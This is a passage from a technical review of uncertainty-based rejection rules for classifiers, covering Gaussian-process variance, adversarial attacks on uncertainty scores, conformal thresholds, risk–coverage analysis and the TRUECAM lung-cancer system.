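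Nearest neighbours appear when the length scale is short compared with the distances between training points. K is then almost a²I, and the variance becomes

v(x) ≈ a² − (a⁴ / (a² + s²)) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ² / ℓ²)

where rᵢ is the distance from x to training point i in feature space. The sum is an unnormalized kernel density estimate. If the length scale is shorter still, the nearest point dominates the sum, and the variance ranks inputs by their distance to it. The plain distance has one advantage, because it keeps growing far from the data, where the GP's variance saturates.

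A GP with a longer length scale differs in how it treats redundant data. Suppose 1,000 training images from a common class share one location in feature space, and 10 images from a rare class share another far away. Let a = 1 and s² = 0.1. The table compares the GP's variance with a density score that sums the kernel values between the input and the training images.

| Location of the new input | Sum of kernel values | GP variance |
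|---|---|---|
| At the common class | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| At the rare class | 10 | 0.01 |
| Two length scales from the common class | 135 | 0.98 |

The density score ranks an empty location near the common class as more familiar than the rare class. The GP avoids this error because, after a few observations at one location, further copies remove little variance. This gives the GP an advantage over a pooled density when classes are unbalanced, but a nearest-neighbour distance or a separate Mahalanobis distance for each class would also avoid the error.

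The published comparisons don't isolate these differences. In *probly*, DDU and SNGP train their networks with different output layers, so both their features and their scores differ. The same is true of DUE and the ordinary Wide ResNet. A cleaner experiment would freeze one trained network and compute an exact GP variance, a Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour distance from the same saved features.

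Anyone building a detector can run this experiment on their own data. The comparison should also include the plain network's maximum probability. The length scale should be set from the training data, for example by starting at the typical distance between neighbouring features and checking that most held-out inputs have a variance well below a². If the GP's variance does no better than the Mahalanobis distance across several seeds, detection alone is not a good reason to use a GP. The GP may still be useful for other reasons, such as giving predictions and their uncertainty from one model, particularly in regression, where there are no class probabilities to use as a baseline.

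### Pretrained features

A large pretrained network changes both the features and the meaning of the test. Evidence on whether a GP helps in this setting is mixed. SNGP greatly improved detection of unsupported requests with BERT features, but with a pretrained ResNet-50 in the *probly* benchmark, it detected unfamiliar inputs less well than an ordinary output layer. Charpentier and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining improved DUE, but their comparison shows that a GP benefits from better features, not that it outperforms other scores on those features.

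Pretraining also makes it harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar. A network pretrained on ImageNet has learned features for many kinds of animals. If someone fine-tunes it to classify vehicles and uses animals as the OOD set, the animals are new to the GP but not to the feature extractor, which probably keeps them well apart from vehicles. Detection may then look better than it would for objects absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning. For a language model pretrained on much of the web, it may be impossible to find a public test set that is certainly new.

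Tests on inputs that the pretraining data may already cover are still valid, since a deployed system can benefit from the same broad features. But the GP's variance measures how well the fine-tuning data cover an input, and its reliability depends on what the feature extractor learned during pretraining. A test for a deployed system should therefore include some inputs created after the pretraining data were collected, or from a specialized source unlikely to be in them, with results on those inputs reported separately.

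## Testing the signal on adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs usually arise without regard to the model, whereas an attacker searches for inputs the model gets wrong. A score that separates house numbers from photographs of animals may therefore still fail to flag an altered photograph of a cat.

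The posterior variance can reveal an attack only if the change that alters the predicted label also moves the features away from the training data. In the earlier two-point example, suppose the training point at −1 belongs to one class and the point at +1 to the other. An input whose feature is at −1 has a variance of 0.09. If an attacker moves the feature just past the midpoint, the predicted label changes and the variance rises to about 0.40, so a rule that rejects variances above 0.2 catches the attack. If the attacker moves the feature to +1 instead, the predicted label still changes, but the variance is again 0.09 and the rule accepts the input.

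The feature extractor determines how much an input must change to move its features from one class's cluster to another's. An upper Lipschitz bound limits how far a small input change can move the features, but the bounds in common use are too loose to rule out a move between clusters.

### Why a GP might resist attacks

Bradshaw and colleagues expected a Gaussian process (GP) to help because of how it extrapolates. One explanation for adversarial examples is that networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model, tiny changes to each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels can add up to a large change in the score. The fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, relies on this.

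An RBF kernel makes the output layer nonlinear in the features, and the GP's mean returns to zero away from the training data. An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer therefore has to move the features close to another class's training data.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which introduced the fast gradient sign method, had already suggested that shallow RBF networks are immune to it, although such networks generalize badly. The paper also reported that deep RBF networks were hard to train. GPDNN could get around this problem, since its last layer has an RBF kernel and it classifies about as accurately as an ordinary network.

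However, the argument covers only the output layer. Everything below it is still an ordinary network, which an attacker may be able to steer.

### GPDNN under attack

Bradshaw and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with a GPDNN built on the same network. They attacked each model on the MNIST test images with the fast gradient sign method. As the changes to the images grew larger, the GPDNN's error rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's.

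They then tested the GPDNN on the examples made against the ordinary network. As the changes grew large, its predictive entropy rose towards 2.3 nats, the value for a uniform prediction over ten digits. The GPDNN also made fewer errors than the ordinary network, but that network is a weak baseline here because the attack was designed for it. A deeper ordinary network, which the attack had not targeted either, had about the same error and log likelihood as the GPDNN.

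Bradshaw and colleagues next ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 1,000 images from each dataset. The attack searches for the smallest change to an image, in Euclidean distance, that alters the predicted label.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts, ordinary network | 0 | 0 |
| Failed attempts, GPDNN | 381 | 207 |
| Average extra distance needed for GPDNN when the attack succeeded | 0.529 (pixels from −1 to 1) | 0.071 (pixels from 0 to 1) |

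The extra distance on CIFAR-10 is tiny, about what you get by changing the three colour values of one pixel by 10 levels out of 256. The fast gradient sign method also worked better against GPDNN on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. GPDNN still did better than the ordinary network, but Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that "both models are very fragile".

We can learn little from the successful attacks about whether GPDNN's uncertainty would expose a determined attacker. On MNIST, the average log probability of the correct digit after a successful attack was −0.83, a probability of about 0.44. The typical altered image was therefore only just across the decision boundary, where even an ordinary classifier is uncertain. An attacker who wanted a confident mistake would keep altering the image past that point.

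### Why failed attacks can mislead

Bradshaw and colleagues warn that the GP's nonlinearity may make its gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples. A step away from an image's own class lowers the probability of the correct label but does not necessarily move the image towards another class. They also ran the Carlini and Wagner attack only with its default settings, and say that tuning might make it more effective.

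This problem is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples exist, but the gradients are too uninformative for the attack to find them. Two of the results suggest that gradient masking affected GPDNN.

On MNIST, GPDNN did worse on fast gradient sign examples made against the ordinary network than on those made against GPDNN itself. An attacker with full access to GPDNN could also use the ordinary network's examples, so the strongest attack on GPDNN must be at least as damaging as they are, and the direct attack was evidently not the strongest.

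The 381 failures also mean only that the attack's search failed, not that no adversarial examples exist. The Carlini and Wagner attack penalizes large changes but sets no maximum, so it could in principle turn a 3 into a genuine 8. Since GPDNN classifies more than 99 percent of ordinary test digits correctly, images that it labels differently certainly exist.

GPDNN's robustmax output is a likely cause. It makes a class's probability depend on its chance of having the highest GP value. If the leading class is 2 standard deviations ahead of its only close rival, the slope of that chance is about 0.05 per standard deviation, but at 6 standard deviations it is about 0.000000006. A search that starts from a confident prediction therefore gets almost no information about which direction to move.

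Gradient attacks can miss adversarial examples even in ordinary GPs. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) tested one point from each of four datasets, using both a gradient attack and a method that computes guaranteed bounds on the GP's predictions. The bounds showed that adversarial examples existed near all four points, but the gradient attack found none for two of them and underestimated the worst case for a third. In a two-dimensional example, the gradient at the test point led away from the decision boundary, so the attack failed however large a step it took.

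### Guarantees for small problems

A guarantee avoids gradient masking because it covers every allowed change to the input, including those no attack has found. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, call a prediction safe in a region around an input if the predicted class is the same everywhere in that region. To check this, they bound the GP's mean and variance over the region and use the results to bound the class probabilities. If these bounds are too loose to decide, the method splits the region into smaller boxes and repeats. It provably reaches any chosen precision in finitely many steps.

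Patanè and colleagues extend the method to regression, more kernels and GPs with inducing points. They measure robustness by how much the class probability can vary within a region. On 50 test points per dataset, GPs fitted with a Laplace approximation were less robust than those fitted with expectation propagation, which usually approximates the posterior more accurately. The difference was about fivefold on two of the four datasets. The number of inducing points had little effect, but more training data improved robustness for two of the three inducing-point methods.

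The method bounds both the mean and the variance, so it could in principle certify a rejection rule by proving that no input in the region is both misclassified and below the variance threshold. But the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions that may change. For images, Patanè and colleagues therefore allowed changes only to salient pixels (ten in one example). Their image classifiers were small and trained on 1,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels.

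Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, prove a lower bound on how many input values an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. The bound holds for every possible input. A prediction counts as confident if the GP's mean is beyond that of the most extreme 5 percent of training points on that side.

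In an example with three inputs, a confident error requires the mean to change by 3.97. The bound shows that altering two inputs can change it by at most 3.94, so an attacker has to alter all three. In a million trials that altered two inputs, the mean changed by at most 3.49, so the true maximum is between 3.49 and 3.94. On small images of the digits 3 and 5, the bound guarantees that an attacker must change at least three pixels. The best guarantee for logistic regression was two pixels, and its accuracy was lower.

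Smith and colleagues leave the variance out of the calculation. The guarantee still holds because including the variance would only add uncertainty, which makes a confident error harder to produce.

These methods analyse GPs on raw inputs. With a deep kernel, a guarantee would also need tight bounds on the features the extractor can produce from inputs in the region. For a large image network, the computed bounds are likely to be too loose to be useful.

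### Thresholds that work until someone targets them

The first direct test of GP uncertainty as a rejection rule gave mixed results. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) trained GP classifiers on four two-class tasks. They rejected any input for which the GP's mean or variance fell outside the range that contained 95 percent of the ordinary test data. According to the abstract, even these untuned thresholds reject adversarial examples in many scenarios.

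The detailed results are less encouraging. The rule worked well on spam, except against the Carlini and Wagner attacks. It gave mixed results on the digits 1 and 9, and poor results on the digits 3 and 8 and on malware. Across the tasks, Carlini and Wagner attacks that minimize Euclidean distance remained effective and hard to detect. Grosse and colleagues suggest this may be related to the RBF kernel, which also uses Euclidean distance.

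None of these attacks was designed to keep the variance low. In a two-class GP, the sign of the mean alone determines the predicted class, so an attacker can change the label while ignoring the variance. Any rise in variance was a side effect that a better-informed attacker could try to avoid.

Grosse, Smith and colleagues tested this kind of attacker in their next paper, *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018). They looked for small changes to an input that made a GP classifier confidently wrong without making it more uncertain than it was about the original. They succeeded on every attempt, although confidence was often 0.948 instead of the intended 0.95. The table shows how little the uncertainty requirement hindered the attacker on the three tasks that have results with and without it.

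| Task | Average change for a confident error | Average change for a confident error with no rise in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

An attacker who may make changes of any size can always replace the input with a genuine member of the other class, so the success rate means little without the size of the changes. Almost all the altered images still looked like the originals. The exception was the task of telling trousers from ankle boots, where the attack needed an average change of 0.194, about ten times as large as for sandals and sneakers.

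The same examples also fooled Bayesian neural networks, which treat their weights as uncertain. Their uncertainty was often low on the examples they got wrong. The paper concludes that uncertainty measures "cannot be used as a defense". This is fair for uncertainty used alone, but the experiments used GPs trained on only 750 examples and did not test a GP on deep features.

### Bayesian networks under attack

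Research on Bayesian neural networks followed a similar course. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) found that model uncertainty increased with attack strength, and concluded that uncertainty could be used to detect attacks effectively. But in *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues point out that this study used only weak fast gradient sign attacks on MNIST.

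Feng and colleagues also examined the code behind several later claims that Bayesian networks are inherently robust. They found implementation errors, and fixing these made the apparent robustness disappear. They then tested four ways of approximating the posterior over the weights, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate of the four. Simple attacks defeated all of them. Detection failed even against attacks designed only to change the label, without accounting for the uncertainty.

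They also found a way to make a rejection rule refuse inputs it should accept. The models were supposed to accept MNIST images and reject clothing images, or accept CIFAR-10 images and reject house numbers. After small changes to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the models rejected mainly those images instead. A system that passes rejected inputs to human reviewers could then send them more cases than they can handle.

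*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes attacks that make a model overconfident from those that make it underconfident, but tests only the first kind. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) develop attacks that can target the entropy of a prediction or the whole predictive distribution. These attacks need only samples from the model's posterior, so they can be used even when the posterior is approximate or intractable. The paper reports that they were notably effective against predictive uncertainty.

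Most work on attacking uncertainty uses ordinary networks, which give no separate epistemic score. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) overstates this gap when it says that only its own research group had previously studied epistemic uncertainty in this setting. Grosse and colleagues targeted a GP's uncertainty directly in their 2018 experiments.

Feng and colleagues did not test GP hybrids such as SNGP or DUE, so their results do not show how easily those models fail. But there is little reason to expect either model's variance to resist an attacker who knows how it works. The variance is a smooth function of the features, and an attacker can try to lower it while also changing the predicted label.

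### What a credible test needs

For a credible test, the tester should assume that the attacker knows the model, the uncertainty score and the threshold, and tries to produce wrong answers that the system accepts. The tester should set the threshold on clean data and keep it fixed during the attack. If the model samples its predictions, as DUE does, the attack should target the average prediction, because random variation between samples may otherwise make the model look more robust than it is.

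In *p-DkNN*, Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022) tested an abstention rule against attackers who knew about it. The rule compares an input's features with those of labelled validation examples at every layer of the network, and abstains unless the distances clearly favour one class. They report that attacks that evade the rule are more likely to change what the image shows, which defeats the purpose of the attack. The rule doesn't use a GP, but the same test would suit one. A GP on the last layer checks only that layer's features, so an attacker has fewer conditions to satisfy.

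Some simple checks can reveal gradient masking. An attack aimed at the model should be at least as effective as adversarial examples made for another model. The attack's success rate should approach 100 percent as the allowed change becomes very large. Gradient-free attacks should not do better than gradient-based ones. GPDNN's MNIST results fail the first check and, given the 381 failed searches, probably the second.

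The detection rate alone is not enough to judge a rejection rule. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 inputs and the model misclassifies 900 of them. A rule that refuses 810 of those 900 has a detection rate of 90 percent. But if it also refuses 10 of the 100 altered inputs that the model still classifies correctly, the system accepts 90 wrong answers and 90 correct ones, so half of the answers it gives are wrong.

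A report should therefore give at least these numbers for the same threshold:

- the share of clean inputs that the rule refuses
- the share of attacked inputs that lead to accepted errors
- the error rate among the attacked inputs that the system answers
- the share of clean inputs that an attacker can get refused by changing them slightly

It should also state the largest change the attacker may make, since all of these numbers except the first depend on it. The ordinary network with the same architecture needs the same test, with its maximum probability as the score. A strong detector deserves as much scrutiny as a strong classifier, because robust classifiers have proved very hard to build, and Feng and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a reliable detector of adversarial examples can be turned into a robust, though inefficient, classifier.

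### Adversarial training with abstention

According to Feng and colleagues, adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its training images, is the only approach whose robustness has held up in experiments at the usual attack strengths. It makes a network harder to fool but does not necessarily make its remaining errors easier to reject.

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested robustness and uncertainty together. They compared six existing forms of adversarial training with their own, EV-AT, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the main tests, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. They used predictive entropy to decide which inputs to reject.

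Their main measure is the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). The curve shows the share of all inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong as coverage rises from 0 to 100 percent. Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking cannot bring the area to zero, because the model accepts all its errors at full coverage. The minimum is e²/2, where e is the error rate.

The next table uses this formula to separate accuracy from ranking quality for a Wide ResNet trained with basic data augmentation and tested on attacked CIFAR-10 images. TRADES and IKL-AT penalize differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. TRADES-AWP also perturbs the weights during training. All values are percentages or percentage points.

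| Training method | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC | Lowest possible AUGRC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6 | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
| TRADES | 52.9 | 12.82 | 11.08 | 1.74 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9 | 11.26 | 9.75 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2 | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| EV-AT | 55.4 | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

Sournac and colleagues write that TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT have high accuracy under attack but comparatively weak AUGRC. The raw values do not support the claim about AUGRC, since these two methods have the best AUGRC of the six existing ones, but the gaps do support the underlying point. IKL-AT is the most accurate method under attack, but its gap is almost three times that of standard adversarial training, which means its errors are harder to separate from its correct answers.

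EV-AT predicts a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities and trains the network to keep that distribution stable under attack. Its gap is close to that of standard adversarial training, and its accuracy is close to that of the most robust methods. It has the highest accuracy on clean images in this setting, at 88.2 percent.

Under attack, models still have to abstain often to keep their error rate low. For models trained with a different augmentation method, Sournac and colleagues measured what share of attacked images each could answer at a 5 percent error rate. TRADES-AWP could answer 26 percent, IKL-AT 23 percent and TRADES-EMFF, another existing method, 18 percent. EV-AT could answer substantially more.

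Even these figures may be optimistic. The main evaluation uses AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks designed to change the predicted label, not to lower the entropy the system uses to decide whether to answer. An attacker who knew the rejection rule could probably get the system to accept more errors.

Adversarial training, which EV-AT uses without a GP, could also help a GP by limiting how far small input changes move the features. To test this, a researcher could fit a GP to the frozen features of an adversarially trained network and attack the predicted label and the GP's variance together. The test should include the same network's predictive entropy as a baseline, to show whether the GP adds anything.

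## Setting and checking a rejection rule

A score becomes a rejection rule once someone chooses a threshold for it. People call such a rule "calibrated" in at least three senses:

- The class probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90 percent of the answers given with 90 percent confidence are correct.
- The rule refuses a known share of familiar inputs, such as 5 percent.
- The answers the system does give have a known error rate.

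None of these definitions implies the others. Well-calibrated probabilities may fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Refusing 5 percent of inputs at random meets the second definition without lowering the error rate. The third can hold on familiar inputs and fail when out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs arrive.

### Chow's rule

The classic way to place the threshold goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose a wrong answer costs E and an abstention costs R, for example the price of a manual check. If an answer is correct with probability p, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Abstaining is cheaper when

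1 − p > R / E

If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a check, the system should answer only when p is at least 0.95. With two classes, p for the more likely answer is never below 0.5, so abstaining never helps if a check is at least half as bad as a mistake.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the rule compares R with the lowest expected loss of any answer. Suppose the loss is 50 for a missed cancer, 5 for a false alarm and R = 1 for a check. If q is the probability of cancer, the expected loss is 50q for answering "no cancer" and 5(1 − q) for answering "cancer". Both exceed 1 when q is between 0.02 and 0.8, so those are the cases to send for a check.

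The same rule covers OOD inputs. If an input is OOD with probability o, and no label is correct for OOD inputs, the chance of a correct answer falls from p to (1 − o)p. At a cost ratio of 20, the model should refuse an input with p = 0.97 once o exceeds about 2 percent.

o depends on both the variance and how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a certain variance is ten times as frequent among OOD inputs as among familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, o is about 1 percent and the system should answer. If one in 100 is OOD, o is about 9 percent and it should abstain.

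### Turning a variance into an error probability

Chow's rule needs a probability, and a posterior variance isn't one. A variance of 0.4 does not mean a 40 percent chance of error, and errors can be frequent on ambiguous inputs where the variance is near zero.

Held-out data can supply the missing link:

1. Set aside labelled inputs that played no part in training or in choosing the kernel parameters.
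2. Record the variance, the largest class probability and whether the prediction was correct for each one.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts correctness from the two scores.
4. On a second held-out set, group inputs with similar predicted error rates and compare the predictions with the actual rates.

Each group must be large enough to estimate its error rate reliably. In a group of 100 inputs with a true error rate of 10 percent, the observed rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

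This mapping is reliable only over the range of variances in the held-out data. An OOD input may have a variance above that range, where the fitted curve is a guess. Rejecting such inputs with a separate variance threshold is safer.

### The risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve shows how well a score can perform. To draw it, we accept the held-out inputs one at a time, from most to least certain, and plot the error rate among the accepted inputs against the share accepted.

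In an invented example, a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 familiar inputs wrong. A rule that rejects 200 inputs, including 60 of the errors, leaves 40 errors among 800 answers. This lowers the error rate from 10 to 5 percent at a coverage of 80 percent, but it also rejects 140 correct answers. By Chow's reasoning, the rule is worth using if avoiding 60 errors outweighs the burden of checking 200 inputs, so an error must be more than about 3.3 times as bad as a check.

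The 5 percent is an estimate. With 40 errors in 800 answers, a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 6.5 percent. Being 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent requires at most 29 errors in 800. This calculation assumes that the threshold was fixed in advance. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one needs a fresh labelled set to check it.

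A perfect score would rank all 100 errors last, so there would be no errors at the same 80 percent coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares classifiers with this ideal. If a classifier's accuracy on all inputs is A, its best possible accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most A, and A/c when c is greater. The paper calls the difference between this best accuracy and the actual accuracy at the same coverage the selective classification gap, which is 5 percentage points in the example.

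The gap is useful for comparing models of different accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot explain that the area under the plain accuracy–coverage curve favours models that are already accurate without abstaining, regardless of the quality of their scores.

In the *probly* benchmark, a single network with no added uncertainty method was highly competitive at deciding which ImageNet predictions to reject. Hofman and colleagues ranked predictions by total uncertainty, where available, and measured the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. The methods that beat the single network differed in how they represented uncertainty, so the researchers suggested that how the underlying ensemble was built mattered more than the representation.

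### Why calibration does not ensure good ranking

Suppose a classifier has a 99 percent chance of being right on each of 800 inputs and a 54 percent chance on each of another 200, so its overall accuracy is 90 percent. One version reports a confidence of 0.9 for every input, and another reports 0.99 or 0.54 to match the input's actual chance. Both are perfectly calibrated. If each version refuses the 200 inputs with the lowest confidence, the second version's expected error rate on the remaining inputs falls to 1 percent. The first version's stays at 10 percent, because its scores are all equal and the refused inputs have to be picked at random.

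Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap into five sources:

- label noise, because some inputs don't determine their label
- approximation error, because the classifier is not the best possible one
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs
- statistical noise from finite data
- a remainder that includes imperfect optimization and changes in the data

For the version with constant confidence, the gap at 80 percent coverage is 10 points. Ranking error accounts for 9 of them, and label noise or approximation error accounts for the other 1.

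The paper's bound on the gap needs a correction. In the two-class case, its formula for approximation error gives zero whenever the classifier predicts class 1, even if class 0 is more likely. If every input has a 30 percent chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier always predicts class 1, the gap at 30 percent coverage is 0.7, but the paper's terms add up to only 0.3. Defining approximation error as the accuracy lost relative to predicting the more likely label raises the total to 0.7 and restores the bound. The distinction between calibration and ranking does not depend on this formula.

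Most common calibration methods only rescale confidence. A strictly increasing rescaling keeps the inputs in the same order, so it doesn't change the risk–coverage curve. Temperature scaling can reorder inputs slightly when there are more than two classes. Rabanser and Papernot cite one study in which it helped selective prediction and another that argues calibration can harm it. In their experiments on vision and language data, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. Only calibrators that used richer information about the input meaningfully improved the ranking.

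Posterior variance may add information that the top probability lacks. If two inputs have the same top probability, the model may be more likely to misclassify the one farther from the training data, and a logistic regression on the top probability and the variance can rank that input lower in confidence. Comparing the risk–coverage curves with and without the variance shows whether it helps.

Rabanser and Papernot suggest remedies for other sources of the gap. They recommend repeated labels for label noise, a larger model for approximation error, and more validation data for statistical noise. When the data changes, they suggest adapting the model to the new data or reweighting the training examples.

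### A conformal threshold

Controlling how often a system refuses familiar inputs is easier than controlling its errors, because it requires no labels. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set thresholds by ranking held-out scores. To refuse at most 5 percent of familiar inputs:

1. Collect n familiar inputs that played no part in training or tuning.
2. Compute the uncertainty score of each and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
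3. Compute 0.95 × (n + 1) and round up to get a position k.
4. Reject a new input if its score is above the kth smallest.

With 1,000 held-out scores, 0.95 × 1,001 is 950.95, which rounds up to 951, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score. If the new input is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,001 inputs is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 50, which has a probability of 50/1,001, just under 5 percent. If the threshold were the 950th smallest score, the probability would be 51/1,001, just over 5 percent.

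The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets. For a particular set of 1,000, the true refusal rate usually lies between about 3.7 and 6.4 percent. Someone who wants about 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 5 percent can use the 962nd smallest score instead.

The average rejection rate can also hide differences between groups. If a rare class makes up 5 percent of the data, a rule could reject 24 percent of that class and 4 percent of everything else, for an overall rate of 5 percent. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class, using that class's held-out scores, controls the rate within each predicted class.

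Saturation can make a rejection rule based on a Gaussian process (GP) fail. If the variance of more than 5 percent of the held-out inputs rounds to the prior variance a², the threshold becomes a². No variance can exceed a², so the rule never rejects anything. A histogram of the held-out variances shows the problem, and a better length scale fixes it.

The procedure does not guarantee how many OOD inputs the rule will catch. If OOD inputs have the same distribution of scores as familiar inputs, the rule will catch about 5 percent of them, and if the network maps them into the middle of the training clusters, the rule may catch none. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who chooses inputs based on the threshold.

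### How OOD inputs change the error rate

On the 1,000 familiar inputs, the rule left 40 errors among 800 answers. If the system also receives 200 OOD inputs and the rule rejects 150 of them, the other 50 count as errors because no answer to them is correct. The system then gives 850 answers, of which 90 are wrong, for an error rate of 10.6 percent. This is slightly worse than the classifier's error rate on familiar inputs without rejection.

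The result depends heavily on how many OOD inputs arrive, even when the rule always catches 75 percent of them.

| OOD inputs per 1,000 familiar ones | OOD inputs answered | Total answers | Error rate on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 5 | 805 | 5.6% |
| 200 | 50 | 850 | 10.6% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,050 | 27.6% |

To keep the error rate at 6 percent with 200 OOD inputs, the system could answer no more than 8 of them, so the rule would have to reject at least 96 percent. To keep it at 5 percent, the rule would have to reject all of them, because errors on familiar inputs already bring the rate to 5 percent. Any stated error rate therefore needs to come with the assumed share and kind of OOD inputs.

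### Deferring treatment decisions with DUE

Some systems base the rejection rule on the number of cases that experts can review. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE this way on data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), which gave extra support to premature babies. The model predicts how much this support would change each child's outcome. Nobody can observe the same child both with and without the support, so the benchmark combines real descriptions of the children with simulated outcomes, for which the true effect is known.

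A predicted treatment effect is trustworthy only if the training data include similar children who received the treatment and similar children who did not. If either group is missing, the prediction's variance should be high. The researchers deferred the cases with the highest variance to an expert and compared this with deferring the same number at random. They deferred 10 percent of cases on the standard data and 50 percent on a harder version, in which the children's characteristics differ more between training and testing.

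The table gives the root-mean-square error of the predicted effects, averaged over 1,000 trials. TARNet is a neural network for predicting treatment effects, and DKLITE is another deep kernel model.

| Method | Standard, random deferral | Standard, by uncertainty | Shifted, random deferral | Shifted, by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
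| TARNet with dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| DKLITE | 1.74 | 1.34 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

On the standard data, using variance to choose which tenth of the cases to defer cut DUE's error by 47 percent, compared with 31 to 33 percent for the two TARNet methods. A rough calculation suggests that the deferred cases accounted for about three quarters of DUE's total squared error. This is good evidence that the variance was high where DUE made its worst mistakes.

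On the shifted data, DUE still has the lowest error, but deferring by uncertainty reduced its error by 36 percent, compared with 45 percent for TARNet with dropout. DUE's lead there comes mainly from better predictions before any deferral. The dataset is also small and describes each child by a short list of characteristics, so the result is weak evidence about performance on images.

### TRUECAM, a complete system for lung-cancer slides

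TRUECAM is a medical system that combines a GP, an OOD detector and a conformal rule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues published it in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, June 2026). Its task is to tell apart two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, from digital images of stained tissue. Each image is so large that the system cuts it into tiles, often thousands.

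The main version works as follows:

1. Train SNGP on the tiles, using Inception-v3, an older convolutional network, as the feature extractor. Every tile gets the diagnosis of its whole slide as its label.
2. Sort the tiles' feature vectors into three clusters. In two of them, one cancer type dominates. Discard the third, which is mixed, and retrain on the rest.
3. For a new slide, discard the tiles that fall into the mixed cluster and average the predictions for the others. If a patient has several slides, average those as well.
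4. Reject slides that an OOD score marks as unfamiliar.
5. Apply a conformal threshold to the patient's class probabilities, and give a diagnosis only if exactly one cancer type passes.

The mixed cluster held two thirds of the training tiles. Many of these probably showed tissue with no sign of either cancer, so their labels were misleading. Removing the same number of tiles at random lowered accuracy, which is evidence that the choice of tiles mattered.

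Zhang and colleagues write that spectral normalization ensures that the network preserves relative distances. The proof behind SNGP requires residual connections, which Inception-v3 lacks, so the case for using SNGP here depends on the results rather than the theory.

#### What the conformal step guarantees

The conformal step uses class probabilities, not the GP's variance. For each of 100 held-out patients with known diagnoses, it computes a score equal to 1 minus the probability of the true cancer type. The threshold for 95 percent coverage is the 96th smallest of these scores. A new patient's prediction set contains every cancer type for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

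If the threshold is 0.8, a type needs a probability of at least 0.2 to enter the set. A patient with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 gets one diagnosis, while a patient with 0.7 and 0.3 gets both, which amounts to an abstention. "Coverage" here means the share of patients whose set contains the true type, not the share who get an answer.

The set can also be empty. With a threshold of 0.3, neither type qualifies for a patient with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Empty sets occurred with TITAN, a large pretrained pathology model whose error rate was already below 5 percent. The builder has to either treat empty sets as abstentions too or set a higher coverage.

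The guarantee applies to all patients together, not separately to those who get a single diagnosis. Suppose the set misses the true type for 50 of 1,000 patients. If the sets for 500 patients include both types, those sets cannot be wrong, so all 50 misses are among the other 500 patients. The error rate on single diagnoses could be 10 percent, even though overall coverage is the guaranteed 95 percent.

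#### Errors and abstentions

The test used slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection. Zhang and colleagues trained 20 models on different splits. For each model, they randomly divided the remaining patients 500 times into 100 for setting the threshold and 89 for testing.

The ordinary Inception-v3 network misclassified about 14 of the 89 patients, or 16 percent. At 95 percent coverage, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than 4, or about 5 percent of those it diagnosed.

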